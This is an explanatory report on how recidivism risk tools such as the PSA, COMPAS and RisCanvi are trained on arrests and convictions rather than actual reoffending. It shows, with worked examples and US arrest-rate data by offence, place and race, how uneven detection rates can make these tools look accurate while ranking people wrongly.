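# How recidivism predictors look accurate when they leave out who gets arrested and convicted

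## Recidivism prediction and the path from offence to criminal record

Recidivism is a return to crime by someone the justice system has already dealt with, and recidivism prediction is the attempt to tell in advance who will reoffend. Judges, prison staff and parole boards have always had to guess at this, long with help from psychiatrists and psychologists. Many judges, staff and boards now also consult a risk tool, a formula or statistical model that scores how likely a person is to reoffend within a set period. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) describe such tools as common aids to pretrial and sentencing decisions across most US states.

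Researchers who build or test a risk tool need to know who reoffended, but they rarely do. They know only who has a new arrest, conviction or prison term on file. In this report, "reoffending" means committing a new offence, whether or not anyone records it. "Recorded outcome" means the arrest, conviction or return to prison used in the data as a substitute for reoffending.

Reoffending and rearrest do not always coincide, so a tool can be right about whom police will rearrest and wrong about who will reoffend. Suppose two men leave jail on the same day and each burgles one house within the year. Police arrest the first man and never connect the second with any crime. If a tool gave the first man a high risk score and the second a low one, its predictions would match the arrest records perfectly, but it would be wrong about the second man, who also reoffended.

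### What goes into a risk tool and what comes out

A risk tool's inputs are features, which are recorded facts about a person, usually age, prior arrests and prior convictions. Some tools also use answers to questions about work, housing or drug use, and designers generally leave out race. The output is a probability, a score on a short scale, or a band such as "low" or "high".

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which US judges see when they decide on release before trial, uses simple arithmetic. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from about 750,000 usable pretrial cases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), the initiative that supports its users. The PSA produces a score for a new arrest, a score for missing court and a yes-or-no flag for violent arrest. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the seven facts that determine the new-arrest score: age at the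 current arrest, a pending charge, a prior misdemeanour conviction, a prior felony conviction, a prior violent conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and a prior sentence to incarceration. All of these except age are entries that police, prosecutors or courts made earlier. Each fact is worth a number of points, and the table in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) converts a total of 0 to a score of 1 and a total of 9 to 13 to the top score, 6.

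*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts were using the PSA by December 2025. The scores there are advisory, and each jurisdiction writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, so the same score can lead to different conditions in different places.

The Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) does the same job with more personal information. The 2003 version required an interview and had eight items on criminal history, the current charge, substance use, employment or education, and living situation, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI)*. Virginia's pretrial agencies completed 42,270 investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial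 Services Agencies* (2025). Most used the VPRAI, but three agencies were trying out the PSA, which the department expects to have in place statewide by the end of 2028.

Two other tools appear often in the research. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale, version 3 (OGRS3), is a British tool that estimates the probability of reconviction. Zilka and colleagues calculated it for Texas defendants and got values from 0.006 to 0.96. COMPAS is a commercial program created in 1998 by Northpointe, now called equivant. Courts in Wisconsin, in Broward County, Florida, and elsewhere have used it, some at sentencing. It uses part of a 137-item questionnaire and a formula that the company keeps secret. A public dispute in 2016 over its treatment of Black defendants made it the best-known recidivism tool.

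Prisons and parole boards have their own risk assessment tools. Prison staff in Catalonia have used one called RisCanvi since 2009, and Catalan law requires a risk assessment before an inmate leaves. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, describe its 43 features, of which 20 cannot change, such as the age when a person's criminal activity began, and 23 can, such as level of education. Staff sort inmates into low, medium and high risk, and judges consider those assessments when they rule on parole. The European Union's AI Act classifies such tools as high-risk and sets requirements for their accuracy and robustness.

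### One offence, from the street to the file

When a man on bail punches someone outside a bar, the decisions of a series of people determine whether the punch is recorded in the data behind a risk tool.

Whether an offence reaches a criminal record depends first on whether a victim or bystander calls the police. If nobody calls and no officer sees the offence, the offender's record looks the same as if he had not committed it. Drug possession and drunk driving have no obvious person to report them. Police usually learn of these offences by looking for them, as Zilka and colleagues point out, so which ones get recorded depends heavily on where officers patrol and whom they stop.

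A call does not guarantee a record either. Police may decline to record the incident as a crime, or record it and investigate no further. An officer who finds the man can arrest him, issue a fine or citation, or give him an informal warning. An arrest, fine or citation usually leaves a record, but a warning typically does not.

Next, the police or the prosecutor, depending on the place, decides whether to bring a charge. Severson and colleagues note that jurisdictions vary widely in which charges prosecutors file, how serious they make them and when they drop them. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Virginia Pretrial Data Project* (2025) lists three routes to a criminal charge in that state: an officer issues a summons to appear in court, an officer makes a custodial arrest and takes the person before a magistrate, or the person faces a direct indictment for a felony without seeing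 a magistrate first. Researchers who count only custodial arrests will miss much of what is charged through a summons or direct indictment.

The Commission's measure of new arrests covers only offences in Virginia, so a defendant arrested only in Maryland counts as having no new arrest. The same limit affects the features used for prediction. When the Commission obtained FBI records for its 2022 defendants, it found that about 30% had a criminal history in other states.

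After the charge, a magistrate or judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The PSA and the VPRAI are tools for this decision. In Virginia's 2023 cohort, 87.2% of defendants were released at some point before their cases ended.

Then the case itself has to end. The prosecutor can drop it, or offer a lesser charge in return for a guilty plea, which the man can accept or refuse. If he refuses, a judge or jury decides. A great many cases drop out here. Of the Virginia defendants who came before a judge or magistrate on a jailable charge between 2021 and 2023, only 52% to 54% had a conviction for any offence in the case, even counting reduced charges. (The Commission stopped following a case after 15 months, so some of the remainder were probably still open.)

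Plea bargains also change what a criminal record shows. *Predicting Recidivism in Georgia Using Lasso Regression Models with Several New Constructs* (2022), the Duddon Evidence to Policy Research Team's entry in a US government forecasting contest, tries to capture this by subtracting each parolee's prior felony convictions from his prior felony arrests, on the theory that a large gap suggests that charges were reduced or dropped in plea bargains. The team acknowledges that the arrests and convictions may come from unrelated episodes, and that the data give no way to check. The same ambiguity affects every tool that uses both counts. A man with five arrests and one conviction may have bargained well, or police may have kept arresting him on thin evidence.

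Last, a judge sentences the man and may put him on probation or send him to prison. If he goes to prison, a parole board may later decide when he leaves. Any entries added to his record along the way will become features the next time someone scores his risk of reoffending.

### Which entry counts as reoffending

Designers of risk tools have to pick one of these entries, such as a new arrest, as the outcome, and the choices differ a good deal. They code the outcome 1 if the entry appears within the set period and 0 if it does not.

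| Tool or test | Recorded outcome | Who has to act before it exists |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new-arrest score | Arrest, citation or summons during pretrial release | Police |
| PSA, as tested by Severson and colleagues | Any new arrest or criminal charge during the pretrial period | Police or prosecutor |
| VPRAI | Missed court date or new arrest while on bail | Court or police |
| COMPAS, in many tests | Rearrest within two years | Police |
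| OGRS3 | Reconviction | Police, prosecutor and court |
| RisCanvi | A new prison sentence, actually served, within five years of release | Police, prosecutor, court and sentencing judge |

Measuring reoffending by an early entry in the record, such as an arrest, misses the fewest real offences. But it also counts people whom no court ever finds guilty, and in Virginia they could be close to half of those counted. A conviction is much better evidence that the person committed the offence, which is one reason Singh and Castillo object to rearrest as an outcome. However, measuring by conviction counts more people who did reoffend as people who did not.

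Even a return to prison doesn't always mean a new offence. Because courts are slow, a person can finish one sentence and then be imprisoned again for a crime committed before it. Singh and Castillo had to write a labelling program based on Catalonia's legal rules to separate these cases from new offending. They refined it with justice department researchers until its labels matched the researchers' own.

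Figures from two Virginia agencies show how much the definition can matter. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services reports a "public safety rate" of 96% for people under pretrial supervision in fiscal year 2025, which suggests that about 4% failed. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission found a new arrest for 18.6% of released defendants in its 2023 cohort. The department counts a failure only when a court revokes bail because of a new arrest, whereas the Commission counts the arrest itself. The figures also cover different groups of people, and supervision may account for part of the gap. Even so, it would be misleading to compare the two figures as rates of reoffending.

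### Measures of accuracy and error

Accuracy, the share of people whose outcomes a tool predicts correctly, is the most obvious measure of the tool but a poor one. In *Accuracy of Prediction Models*, Gottfredson and Gottfredson use parole to explain why. If 20% of parolees fail, a board that predicts success for everybody is right 80% of the time, so a statistical device with 78% accuracy is worse than no device. The share of people who have the outcome, here 20%, is called the base rate.

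Singh and Castillo found that RisCanvi was 71.5% accurate for 1,881 people who left Catalan prisons in 2019. About 29% of them returned to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been almost as accurate, at about 71%.

Researchers therefore prefer measures of how well a score separates people who have the outcome from those who do not. The most common is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Severson and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.678 for the PSA's new-arrest score in 10,872 New Mexico felony cases, which is "fair" by the benchmarks they adopt. At that level, a randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest or charge scores higher than one without about 68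 times in 100, counting ties as half.

The same data show what a fair AUC means in practice for a judge. The share of defendants with no new arrest or charge while their cases were open fell at every step of the scale, from 92.0% at a score of 1 to 59.6% at a score of 6. The scores put the groups in the right order, but most defendants with the worst possible score had no new arrest or charge.

An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. A tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in each group. For example, if 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women with a score of 6 have a new arrest, the tool is calibrated by sex at that score. It would not be if only 25 of the women had one. Severson and colleagues could not run this check by race in New Mexico because race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the sample.

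The remaining two measures apply once someone sets a cutoff score and treats everyone above it as a predicted reoffender. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. RisCanvi flagged 5.2% of the people who did not return to prison. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag. RisCanvi failed to flag 84.3% of the people who did return. The two rates usually trade off against each other, since a lower cutoff catches more of the people who return but also wrongly flags more of those who do not.

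The false positive and false negative rates both depend on criminal records to determine which predictions were wrong. A man who leaves prison with a high-risk label and burgles houses for five years without being arrested counts as a false positive.

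## What the model leaves out: the chance that an offence is recorded

That burglar is a hidden reoffender, someone who reoffends without a recorded outcome. The number of hidden reoffenders depends on the detection rate, the probability that an offence leads to the recorded outcome. Risk tools usually don't include this rate.

### The formula behind a recorded outcome

Take everyone who shares a set of features, such as men aged 25 with two prior arrests, and call that set of features x. Three quantities determine how many of these men will have a recorded outcome:

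- y(x) is the share who reoffend.
- d(x) is the detection rate, here the share of those reoffenders whose reoffending leads to a record.
- w(x) is the share of the other men who get a record anyway, for example through a wrongful arrest.

Everyone with a record either reoffended or did not, so the share with a record, r(x), is the sum of two parts:

r(x) = y(x) × d(x) + (1 − y(x)) × w(x)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 such men reoffend, the detection rate is 30%, and police wrongly arrest 1% of the other 600. Then 120 reoffenders and 6 innocent men have a new arrest, so r(x) is 12.6%.

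Computer scientists use the same formula in positive-unlabelled learning, where only some of the cases that have a property are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of diabetes. Doctors often fail to diagnose it, so a medical file without the diagnosis does not prove that the patient does not have the disease.

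Researchers in this field normally assume that no case gets a label by mistake. That removes w(x) and leaves r(x) = y(x) × d(x). *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves this version in a few lines. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, apply it to rearrest. They also leave out false arrests, which they admit is implausible and done only to simplify the mathematics.

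False arrests matter most among people who rarely reoffend. If 100 of 1,000 people reoffend and the detection rate is 30%, then 30 reoffenders have a new arrest. If police also arrest 1% of the other 900, then 9 of the 39 people with a new arrest, almost a quarter, are innocent. *The Limits of Recidivism* (National Academies, 2022) notes that arrests without convictions can mean that police rounded up "the usual suspects", none of whom committed the crime. Counting convictions instead of arrests reduces these errors but misses more reoffenders, and the report says nobody knows which problem is bigger. The calculations below set w(x) to zero.

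### What goes into the detection rate

The detection rate is itself a product, with one factor for each stage between the offence and the record:

d = P(police learn of the offence) × P(arrest, once they know) × P(charge, after an arrest) × P(conviction, after a charge)

Each factor applies only to offences that passed the previous stage. Suppose that, of 1,000 offences, police learn of 500 and make arrests for 200. Prosecutors then file charges for 160 and win convictions for 96. The detection rate is 20% for a tool that predicts rearrest and 9.6% for one that predicts reconviction, although the offences are the same.

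Because the factors multiply, small differences between places can produce a large one. If police in one district are 1.5 times as likely to learn of an offence as police in another, and 1.5 times as likely to make an arrest when they do, an offence there is 2.25 times as likely to lead to an arrest. Later stages can narrow the gap, for example if prosecutors drop more cases where police make arrests on weak evidence.

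Risk tools score people, though, and one person can commit several offences. d(x) depends only on whether at least one of them leads to a record. If each burglary independently carries a 10% chance of arrest, a man who commits ten has a 65% chance of at least one new arrest. Frequent offenders therefore have higher detection rates than occasional ones, even if police treat every offence alike.

### Two neighbourhoods with the same reoffending

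In *Measuring what you care about*, Lumley (2018) describes two groups of people who reoffend equally often, but the justice system is more likely to arrest and convict people in one group than in the other. A model fitted to reconvictions will give that group higher scores, and its later convictions will seem to confirm the scores.

Suppose 1,000 people return from jail to each of two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, and 40% of each group reoffend. Police patrol Northside more heavily, so the detection rate is 50% there and 25% in Southside.

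| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 400 | 400 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 25% |
| People with a new arrest | 200 | 100 |
| Hidden reoffenders | 200 | 300 |

A model that uses neighbourhood as its only feature will learn to give everyone in Northside a score of 20% and everyone in Southside a score of 10%. These scores are perfectly calibrated for rearrest, since 20% of the people who score 20% are arrested again, as are 10% of those who score 10%.

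The model also ranks people better than chance. Its AUC for rearrest is calculated by pairing each of the 300 people who have a new arrest with each of the 1,700 who do not. Of these 510,000 pairs, the model ranks 180,000 correctly, because the person with the arrest lives in Northside and the other in Southside. It ranks 80,000 wrongly, because the reverse is true. In the remaining 250,000, both people live in the same neighbourhood and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The AUC is (180,000 + 125,000) / 510,000, or 0.60.

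For reoffending, the AUC is 0.50, the same as tossing a coin. Each neighbourhood has half of the 800 reoffenders and half of the 1,200 people who did not reoffend, so knowing where someone lives does not help tell the two groups apart. The scores are also miscalibrated, since the true rate of reoffending is twice the score in Northside and four times the score in Southside.

An AUC of 0.60 is low, but the PSA's new-arrest score reached only 0.678 in New Mexico. In the example, differences in policing alone raise the AUC more than halfway from chance (0.50) to that level, though this does not show that the PSA's accuracy comes from policing.

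People with a new arrest are also a skewed sample of the people who reoffended. Northside has half of all reoffenders but two-thirds of those recorded. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* gives the general rule that a group's share of recorded reoffenders equals its share of all reoffenders times its detection rate, divided by the average detection rate. Northside's detection rate is 50% and the average is 37.5%, so its share is 50% × 50 / 37.5, or 67%. Anyone who studies only recorded reoffenders to learn about all reoffenders will therefore give Northside too much weight.

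Among people without a new arrest, 200 of the 800 in Northside (25%) and 300 of the 900 in Southside (33%) had reoffended. In Southside, where the scores are lower, the lack of a new arrest is therefore weaker evidence that a person did not reoffend.

### Why more data cannot separate offending from detection

A researcher who has only the arrest data knows that the rearrest rates are 20% and 10%, but doesn't know the reoffending or detection rates. Many combinations of reoffending and detection rates would produce these rearrest rates, and they have very different implications for the model.

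| Possible explanation | Northside: reoffending × detection | Southside: reoffending × detection | AUC for rearrest | AUC for reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only detection differs | 40% × 50% | 40% × 25% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only reoffending differs | 40% × 50% | 20% × 50% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Police catch everyone | 20% × 100% | 10% × 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Southside is more dangerous | 25% × 80% | 50% × 20% | 0.60 | 0.37 |

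If the last row is true, the model is worse than a coin toss, since it gives the lower score to the people who reoffend more. The arrest data can't rule that row out. With ten million people instead of 2,000, the researcher could measure the 20% and 10% rates more precisely, but she would still have one known number and two unknown ones for each neighbourhood. A better algorithm has the same limit, because it can only improve the estimate of r(x).

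Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, say that finding both factors from their product is "clearly impossible in general". Bekker and Davis note that a model with a detection rate of 1 for everyone can fit the observed labels perfectly and still be wrong. Designers make this assumption, the "police catch everyone" row, when they treat rearrest as reoffending, usually without stating it.

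The problem becomes solvable only with information that is not in the records. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, assume that both factors follow logistic curves, which are S-shaped and turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. Under that assumption, the exact shape of r(x) across many features can reveal the two curves that produced it.

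Even then, nobody can tell from the data which curve describes offending and which describes detection, because swapping them gives the same product. Rejchel and colleagues settle this by assuming that the weights in the true-outcome curve are larger in total than those in the labelling curve. For a risk tool, this means assuming that a person's features have more to do with whether he reoffends than with whether police catch him. That may well be true, but it is close to the point in dispute, so a researcher who assumes it cannot then present it as a finding.

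Bekker and Davis instead assume that the chance of a label depends only on some of the features, and that the researcher knows which ones. It also helps if every combination of those features includes some cases that certainly have the property. They give the example of web pages, where any page with a "buy" button is commercial, whether or not someone has labelled it as commercial. It is hard to think of a comparable fact about a person leaving prison, because no ordinary feature makes reoffending certain.

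The other option is to measure detection separately. Zilka and colleagues rearrange the formula so that the number of crimes equals the number of arrests divided by the arrest rate, and they take the arrest rate from national surveys of victims and drug users. They say estimating offending is essentially impossible for individuals but feasible for subpopulations. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the surveys, which have gaps of their own.

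The same ambiguity affects trends over time. The share of people who return to US prisons within three years of release has fallen below 40%, according to the Council on Criminal Justice. It is unclear whether the share fell because people leaving prison commit fewer crimes and break fewer rules of supervision, or because the justice system changed how it responds to them.

### When the omission does no harm

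If the detection rate is the same for everyone, leaving it out does not change how people rank. If police detect 50% of reoffenders whatever their features, every r(x) is exactly half of y(x), and the person with the higher score is still more likely to reoffend. Bekker and Davis point out that a researcher who knows the constant rate can recover the true probabilities by dividing by it. A researcher who doesn't know the rate can still rank people correctly but can't recover their probabilities of reoffending. This matters if, say, a judge wants to detain only people with more than a 30% chance of reoffending.

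A constant recording rate makes a tool look slightly worse than it is. In the "only reoffending differs" row of the table, the AUC is 0.62 for reoffending but 0.60 for rearrest. Undetected reoffenders have the same mix of scores as detected ones, so counting them as non-reoffenders makes the two groups' scores more similar.

The detection rate does not have to be the same for every person. Detection depends partly on luck, such as whether a neighbour happened to look out of the window, but this luck averages out among people with the same features, and only the average d(x) enters the formula. If detection rises with the risk of reoffending, the scores exaggerate the differences between people but still rank them correctly. Detection plausibly rises in this way where high-risk people commit more offences and so give police more chances to catch them. This is probably the best argument for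 trusting rankings based on arrests.

The ranking is wrong when the person less likely to reoffend has a high enough detection rate to outweigh the difference in risk. Suppose Ana has a 40% chance of reoffending and Ben has a 30% chance. Her risk is 1.33 times his, so he gets the higher score if his detection rate is more than 1.33 times hers. When two people are equally likely to reoffend, as in Northside and Southside, any difference in detection gives one a higher score than the other.

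Factors other than patrols can also cause the difference. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes that two people can have the same risk of committing a violent crime but different risks of rearrest, because they tend to commit different types of violent crime. It also notes that tools trained on rearrest can be expected to underestimate reoffending for groups who are more common in cities with low arrest rates.

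Police miss some guilty people and arrest some innocent ones. The National Academies committee cautions that researchers cannot simply assume these errors cancel out and leave the overall rate correct, as random mistakes do in the standard textbook treatment of measurement error. In Northside, police miss 200 of the 400 reoffenders, so they would have to arrest 200 of the 600 innocent people to get the overall rate right, and the records would still be wrong about 400 people.

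### Three things people mean by "leaving out" the arrest process

Critics often say that risk tools ignore policing. This criticism can refer to any of three problems, and fixing one does not fix the others.

The outcome model has no detection rate, the chance that an offence is recorded. The designers treat a new arrest as reoffending and no new arrest as not reoffending. This is a specification error, a mistake in the form of the model. It causes label bias when the gap between recorded and true outcomes varies with people's characteristics. The error is also common in tests of the tools. Most research on algorithmic bias effectively uses arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, according to Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*.

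Another is that the features include nothing about policing, such as the number of patrols where a person lives. If the outcome is still rearrest, adding that information only makes the tool better at predicting rearrest. In the two-neighbourhood example, the model already has a perfect indicator of policing, and that indicator causes the whole problem. If the designers removed it, everyone would get a score of 15%, and the AUC would be 0.50 for both rearrest and reoffending. This would lower the tool's measured accuracy without making it worse at predicting who reoffends.

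But removing neighbourhood is not always right. If only reoffending differs between the two places, neighbourhood helps predict it, and dropping it lowers the AUC for reoffending from 0.62 to 0.50. The arrest data are identical in both situations, so a designer cannot decide whether to include neighbourhood by checking which version predicts rearrest better. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) conclude in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that the choice of features often rests on assumptions that researchers cannot verify. Even without neighbourhood, other features, such as prior arrests, can reflect policing.

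The data also lack outcomes for people who were never released. A defendant in jail has very little opportunity to commit a new offence in the community, so nobody finds out what he would have done if a judge had released him. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels: outcomes are available only for people whom an earlier decision released, searched or otherwise selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) treats it separately from label bias. The two problems are distinct because arrest records would still miss hidden reoffenders if judges released everyone, while detecting every offence would not show what people in jail would have done if released.

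### Whether rearrest is itself the right target

Some defenders of risk tools could accept all of this and reply that it is irrelevant, because the tools are supposed to predict rearrest. The PSA's score is openly a score for new arrests, so it doesn't mislead a judge who reads it that way. Anyone can also check the prediction against the records later, which is impossible for a prediction about offences that are never discovered.

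For planning, this reply is correct. A jail administrator who wants to know how many people police will bring in from Northside and Southside needs the figure of 300, which the model supplies. She does not need to count the 500 hidden reoffenders, because they will not need a cell. The National Academies committee lists forecasting prison beds as a common use of recidivism data, and says such forecasts have long included returns to prison from parole. Das and Butts (2026), in *Recidivism*, observe that police agencies track rearrests, probation offices track revocations and prison administrators track readmissions. Each measure makes sense for an agency that wants to know its own future workload.

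A workload forecast still depends on policing staying as it is. If the police chief moved patrols until the detection rate was 37.5% in both neighbourhoods, each would have 150 new arrests. The forecast total of 300 would still be right, but the forecast for each neighbourhood would be wrong.

Judging how dangerous a person is requires estimating the chance that they will commit an offence, whether or not it leads to an arrest. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail to protect the public is trying to prevent the offence itself. Fogliato and colleagues argue that a crime harms society even if no one is arrested for it. On that view, a burglary that police never solve counts as much as one that they do.

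The two purposes can lead to different verdicts on the same policy. Suppose there is room in jail for 500 of the 2,000 people in the example, and judges fill it with people from Northside because their scores are higher. This prevents 100 rearrests, while jailing 500 people from Southside would prevent only 50. Measured by rearrests, using the scores doubles the benefit of detention. But either choice detains 200 people who would have reoffended, so using the scores protects potential victims no better than jailing people from Southside would. The burden of detention, meanwhile, falls entirely on people from Northside.

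Treating rearrest as a measure of danger also makes a person's estimated risk depend on how often offences are detected. If the city halved the detection rate in Northside, the rearrest rate there would fall from 20% to 10%. Everyone in the neighbourhood would then count as half as risky, although the same 400 people would still reoffend.

Defenders have a reasonable point about checking predictions. A court should be wary of a forecast that no evidence could contradict, and arrests are at least documented. But this is a reason to be modest about predicting danger, and it does not make an arrest forecast a forecast of danger. Das and Butts allow that tools built on recidivism data may be technically accurate about the link between past and future events "generated by the justice system". To draw conclusions about a defendant's behaviour from such a tool, a judge has to assume that the chance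 of detection is roughly the same for the people being compared, or that it rises with their true risk. Whether either assumption holds depends on how much the chances of arrest and conviction vary.

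## How much the chance of arrest and conviction varies

The chance that an offence leads to an arrest depends heavily on the type of offence and the city where it happens. It also differs by race, but not always in the same direction. In US data, a reported robbery is less likely to lead to an arrest if the offender is Black, but a drug offence is more likely to.

### Violent offences in 16 states

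The figures for robbery come from *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, which uses data from the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS). Police agencies use NIBRS to tell the FBI about the incidents they know of, including those that never led to an arrest. The researchers took the 16 states that reported all their crime data through NIBRS in 2014. They kept incidents from 2007 to 2016 with one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or White, and dropped cases that police closed for outside reasons such as the offender's death. That left about 3.5 million incidents. Most Hispanic people count as White in these data.

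| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Murders are more than two and a half times as likely to lead to an arrest as rapes. Such differences distort a risk tool's scores even when race plays no part. Suppose that after release, Carl has a 20% chance of committing a rape and Dan has a 20% chance of committing an aggravated assault, and that the police would hear of either offence. Across all reported incidents in the 16 states, including those with several victims or offenders, the arrest rate was 24% for rape and 50% for aggravated assault. Carl's chance of rearrest is 4.8% and Dan's is 10%, so a tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would give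 Dan about twice Carl's score. The researchers warn that this could lead judges to treat sex offenders too leniently.

True detection rates are lower than the arrest rates in the table, because NIBRS has no record of unreported offences. According to a national survey of victims, police heard about only two in five violent victimisations in 2019. If that share held for simple assault, and half of reported assaults led to an arrest, the detection rate would be about 20%.

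### Memphis, Nashville and the racial gap

White offenders have a higher arrest rate than Black offenders for all five offences. Much of the gap comes from where the offences happen, so the gap alone doesn't show that police are more lenient with Black offenders.

In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault is 20 percentage points higher for White offenders than for Black offenders. Memphis police make an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders there are Black. In Nashville and its surrounding area, the arrest rate is 54%, and 57% of the offenders are Black. Within each area, Black and White offenders have similar arrest rates. But Memphis has 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate lowers the statewide rate for Black offenders and has little effect on the rate for White offenders.

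Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures. The city accounts for 36% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and 2% of those by White offenders. Its arrest rate is 20%, compared with 43% in the rest of the state.

Place explains only part of the gap. For simple assault, the average gap within states is 6 points, less than half the gap in the pooled data, and some of it remains within individual police agencies. In South Carolina, the gap is large both in the main cities and around them.

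Because of Memphis, a tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would tend to underestimate the risk of Black defendants, the opposite of the bias critics usually describe.

Agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tend to make arrests in a smaller share of cases, though the correlation is modest (−0.29). One possible reason is that police put less work into assaults and robberies with Black victims. Another is that residents who expect bad treatment from the police have less reason to help them find a suspect. Arrest rates by the race of victim and offender fit either explanation. For aggravated assault, the rate is 62% when both are White, 43% when both are Black, and 51% when their races differ, regardless of which one is the offender.

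Some agencies may also leave out incidents that end without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look high. Arrest rates for simple assault range from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont, and nobody can tell from NIBRS how much of that range comes from differences in policing and how much from differences in reporting. Some places also require officers to make an arrest when they respond to domestic violence, which would raise the rate for simple assault.

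### Why the regressions do not isolate race

The researchers also tried to compare similar incidents. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each fact about an incident changes the odds of an arrest while holding the other facts fixed. The facts included the age, sex and race of both people involved, whether they knew each other, injuries, weapons, the time of day and the size of the police force.

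Most of the racial gap disappeared for assault. A White offender's odds of arrest were 3% to 4% higher than a similar Black offender's for the two kinds of assault, and about 27% higher for robbery. For rape and murder, the researchers found no statistically significant difference. Whether the victim knew the offender mattered much more than race. Robbers who were strangers to their victims had odds of arrest less than half those of other robbers.

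The researchers then checked whether their model had the right form and decided that it did not. The estimated effect of race changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which incidents they gave more weight, whereas in a model with the right form it would have stayed about the same. Being White generally went with higher odds of arrest when the victim was White, but this association was weaker or even reversed when the victim was Black. For assaults, the effect of being White was positive in agencies with a mix of Black and White offenders, and weak or negative where nearly all offenders were of one race.

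Any single estimate of "the effect of race" therefore depends on which incidents are in the data. The researchers decline to draw causal conclusions from their regressions and point out that earlier studies reported single estimates from very similar models. The raw differences between cities and offences do not depend on the model, and they are large enough to undermine the idea that everyone has the same detection rate.

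### Drug offences and drink-driving

NIBRS misses most drug use, so researchers use surveys to estimate arrest rates. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health asks a sample of Americans each year about their drug use, drink-driving and arrests. Zilka and colleagues used the answers to estimate arrest rates among people who admitted an offence in the past year, as a step towards re-testing risk tools. The rate for drug use was very low. For drug offences and drink-driving, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than White men to be arrested.

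*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites national figures in which Black people are 12.5% of illegal drug users and 29% of those arrested for drug offences. These shares imply that a Black user is about 2.9 times as likely to be arrested as other users.

Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, estimated enforcement rates by county. They divided the number of marijuana incidents that police recorded by the estimated number of days on which residents used marijuana, separately for Black and White residents. The enforcement ratio is the Black rate divided by the White rate. A ratio of 2 means that a day's use by a Black resident is twice as likely to enter police records as a day's use by a White resident. In 2017–2019 the ratio was above 2 in 1,494 of about 2,080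 counties, above 5 in 734, and below 0.5 in 13.

Some of this gap reflects how easy the offence is to see. Among men aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, 35% of Black users had last bought marijuana in public, compared with 20% of White users. Black users also bought it more often (on 10 days a month, compared with 7) and were nearly twice as likely to buy from a stranger. When the researchers counted days of buying in public instead of days of use, the number of counties with a ratio above 2 fell from 1,494 to 574.

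Public buying is an imperfect measure of exposure to arrest, because most marijuana incidents are for possession and the survey has no questions about how often people carry marijuana or smoke it outdoors. The remaining gap could therefore reflect differences in other visible habits, unequal policing or both. The county figures also depend on the assumption that people of the same race, age, sex and poverty status use marijuana equally often everywhere. Respondents probably under-report their drug use, and Black respondents may do so more, but Butcher and colleagues judge this effect too small to explain the disparity.

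Police were also more than twice as likely to make an arrest for drink-driving by a Black resident in 73% of the counties with data, and for drunkenness in 62%. Counties with a high ratio for either offence tended to have a high ratio for marijuana too.

Researchers have argued for years over whether policing or behaviour explains such gaps. Butcher and colleagues describe a dispute over drug arrests in Seattle, where a 2006 study concluded that race-neutral factors could not account for the large racial disparities. A follow-up study attributed the disparities to police concentrating on high-crime areas, regardless of residents' race, and so meeting more minority residents. The dispute matters a great deal for judging the police but less for a risk tool, because under either explanation two people who commit the same drug offence have different chances of arrest, and the tool will score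 them differently.

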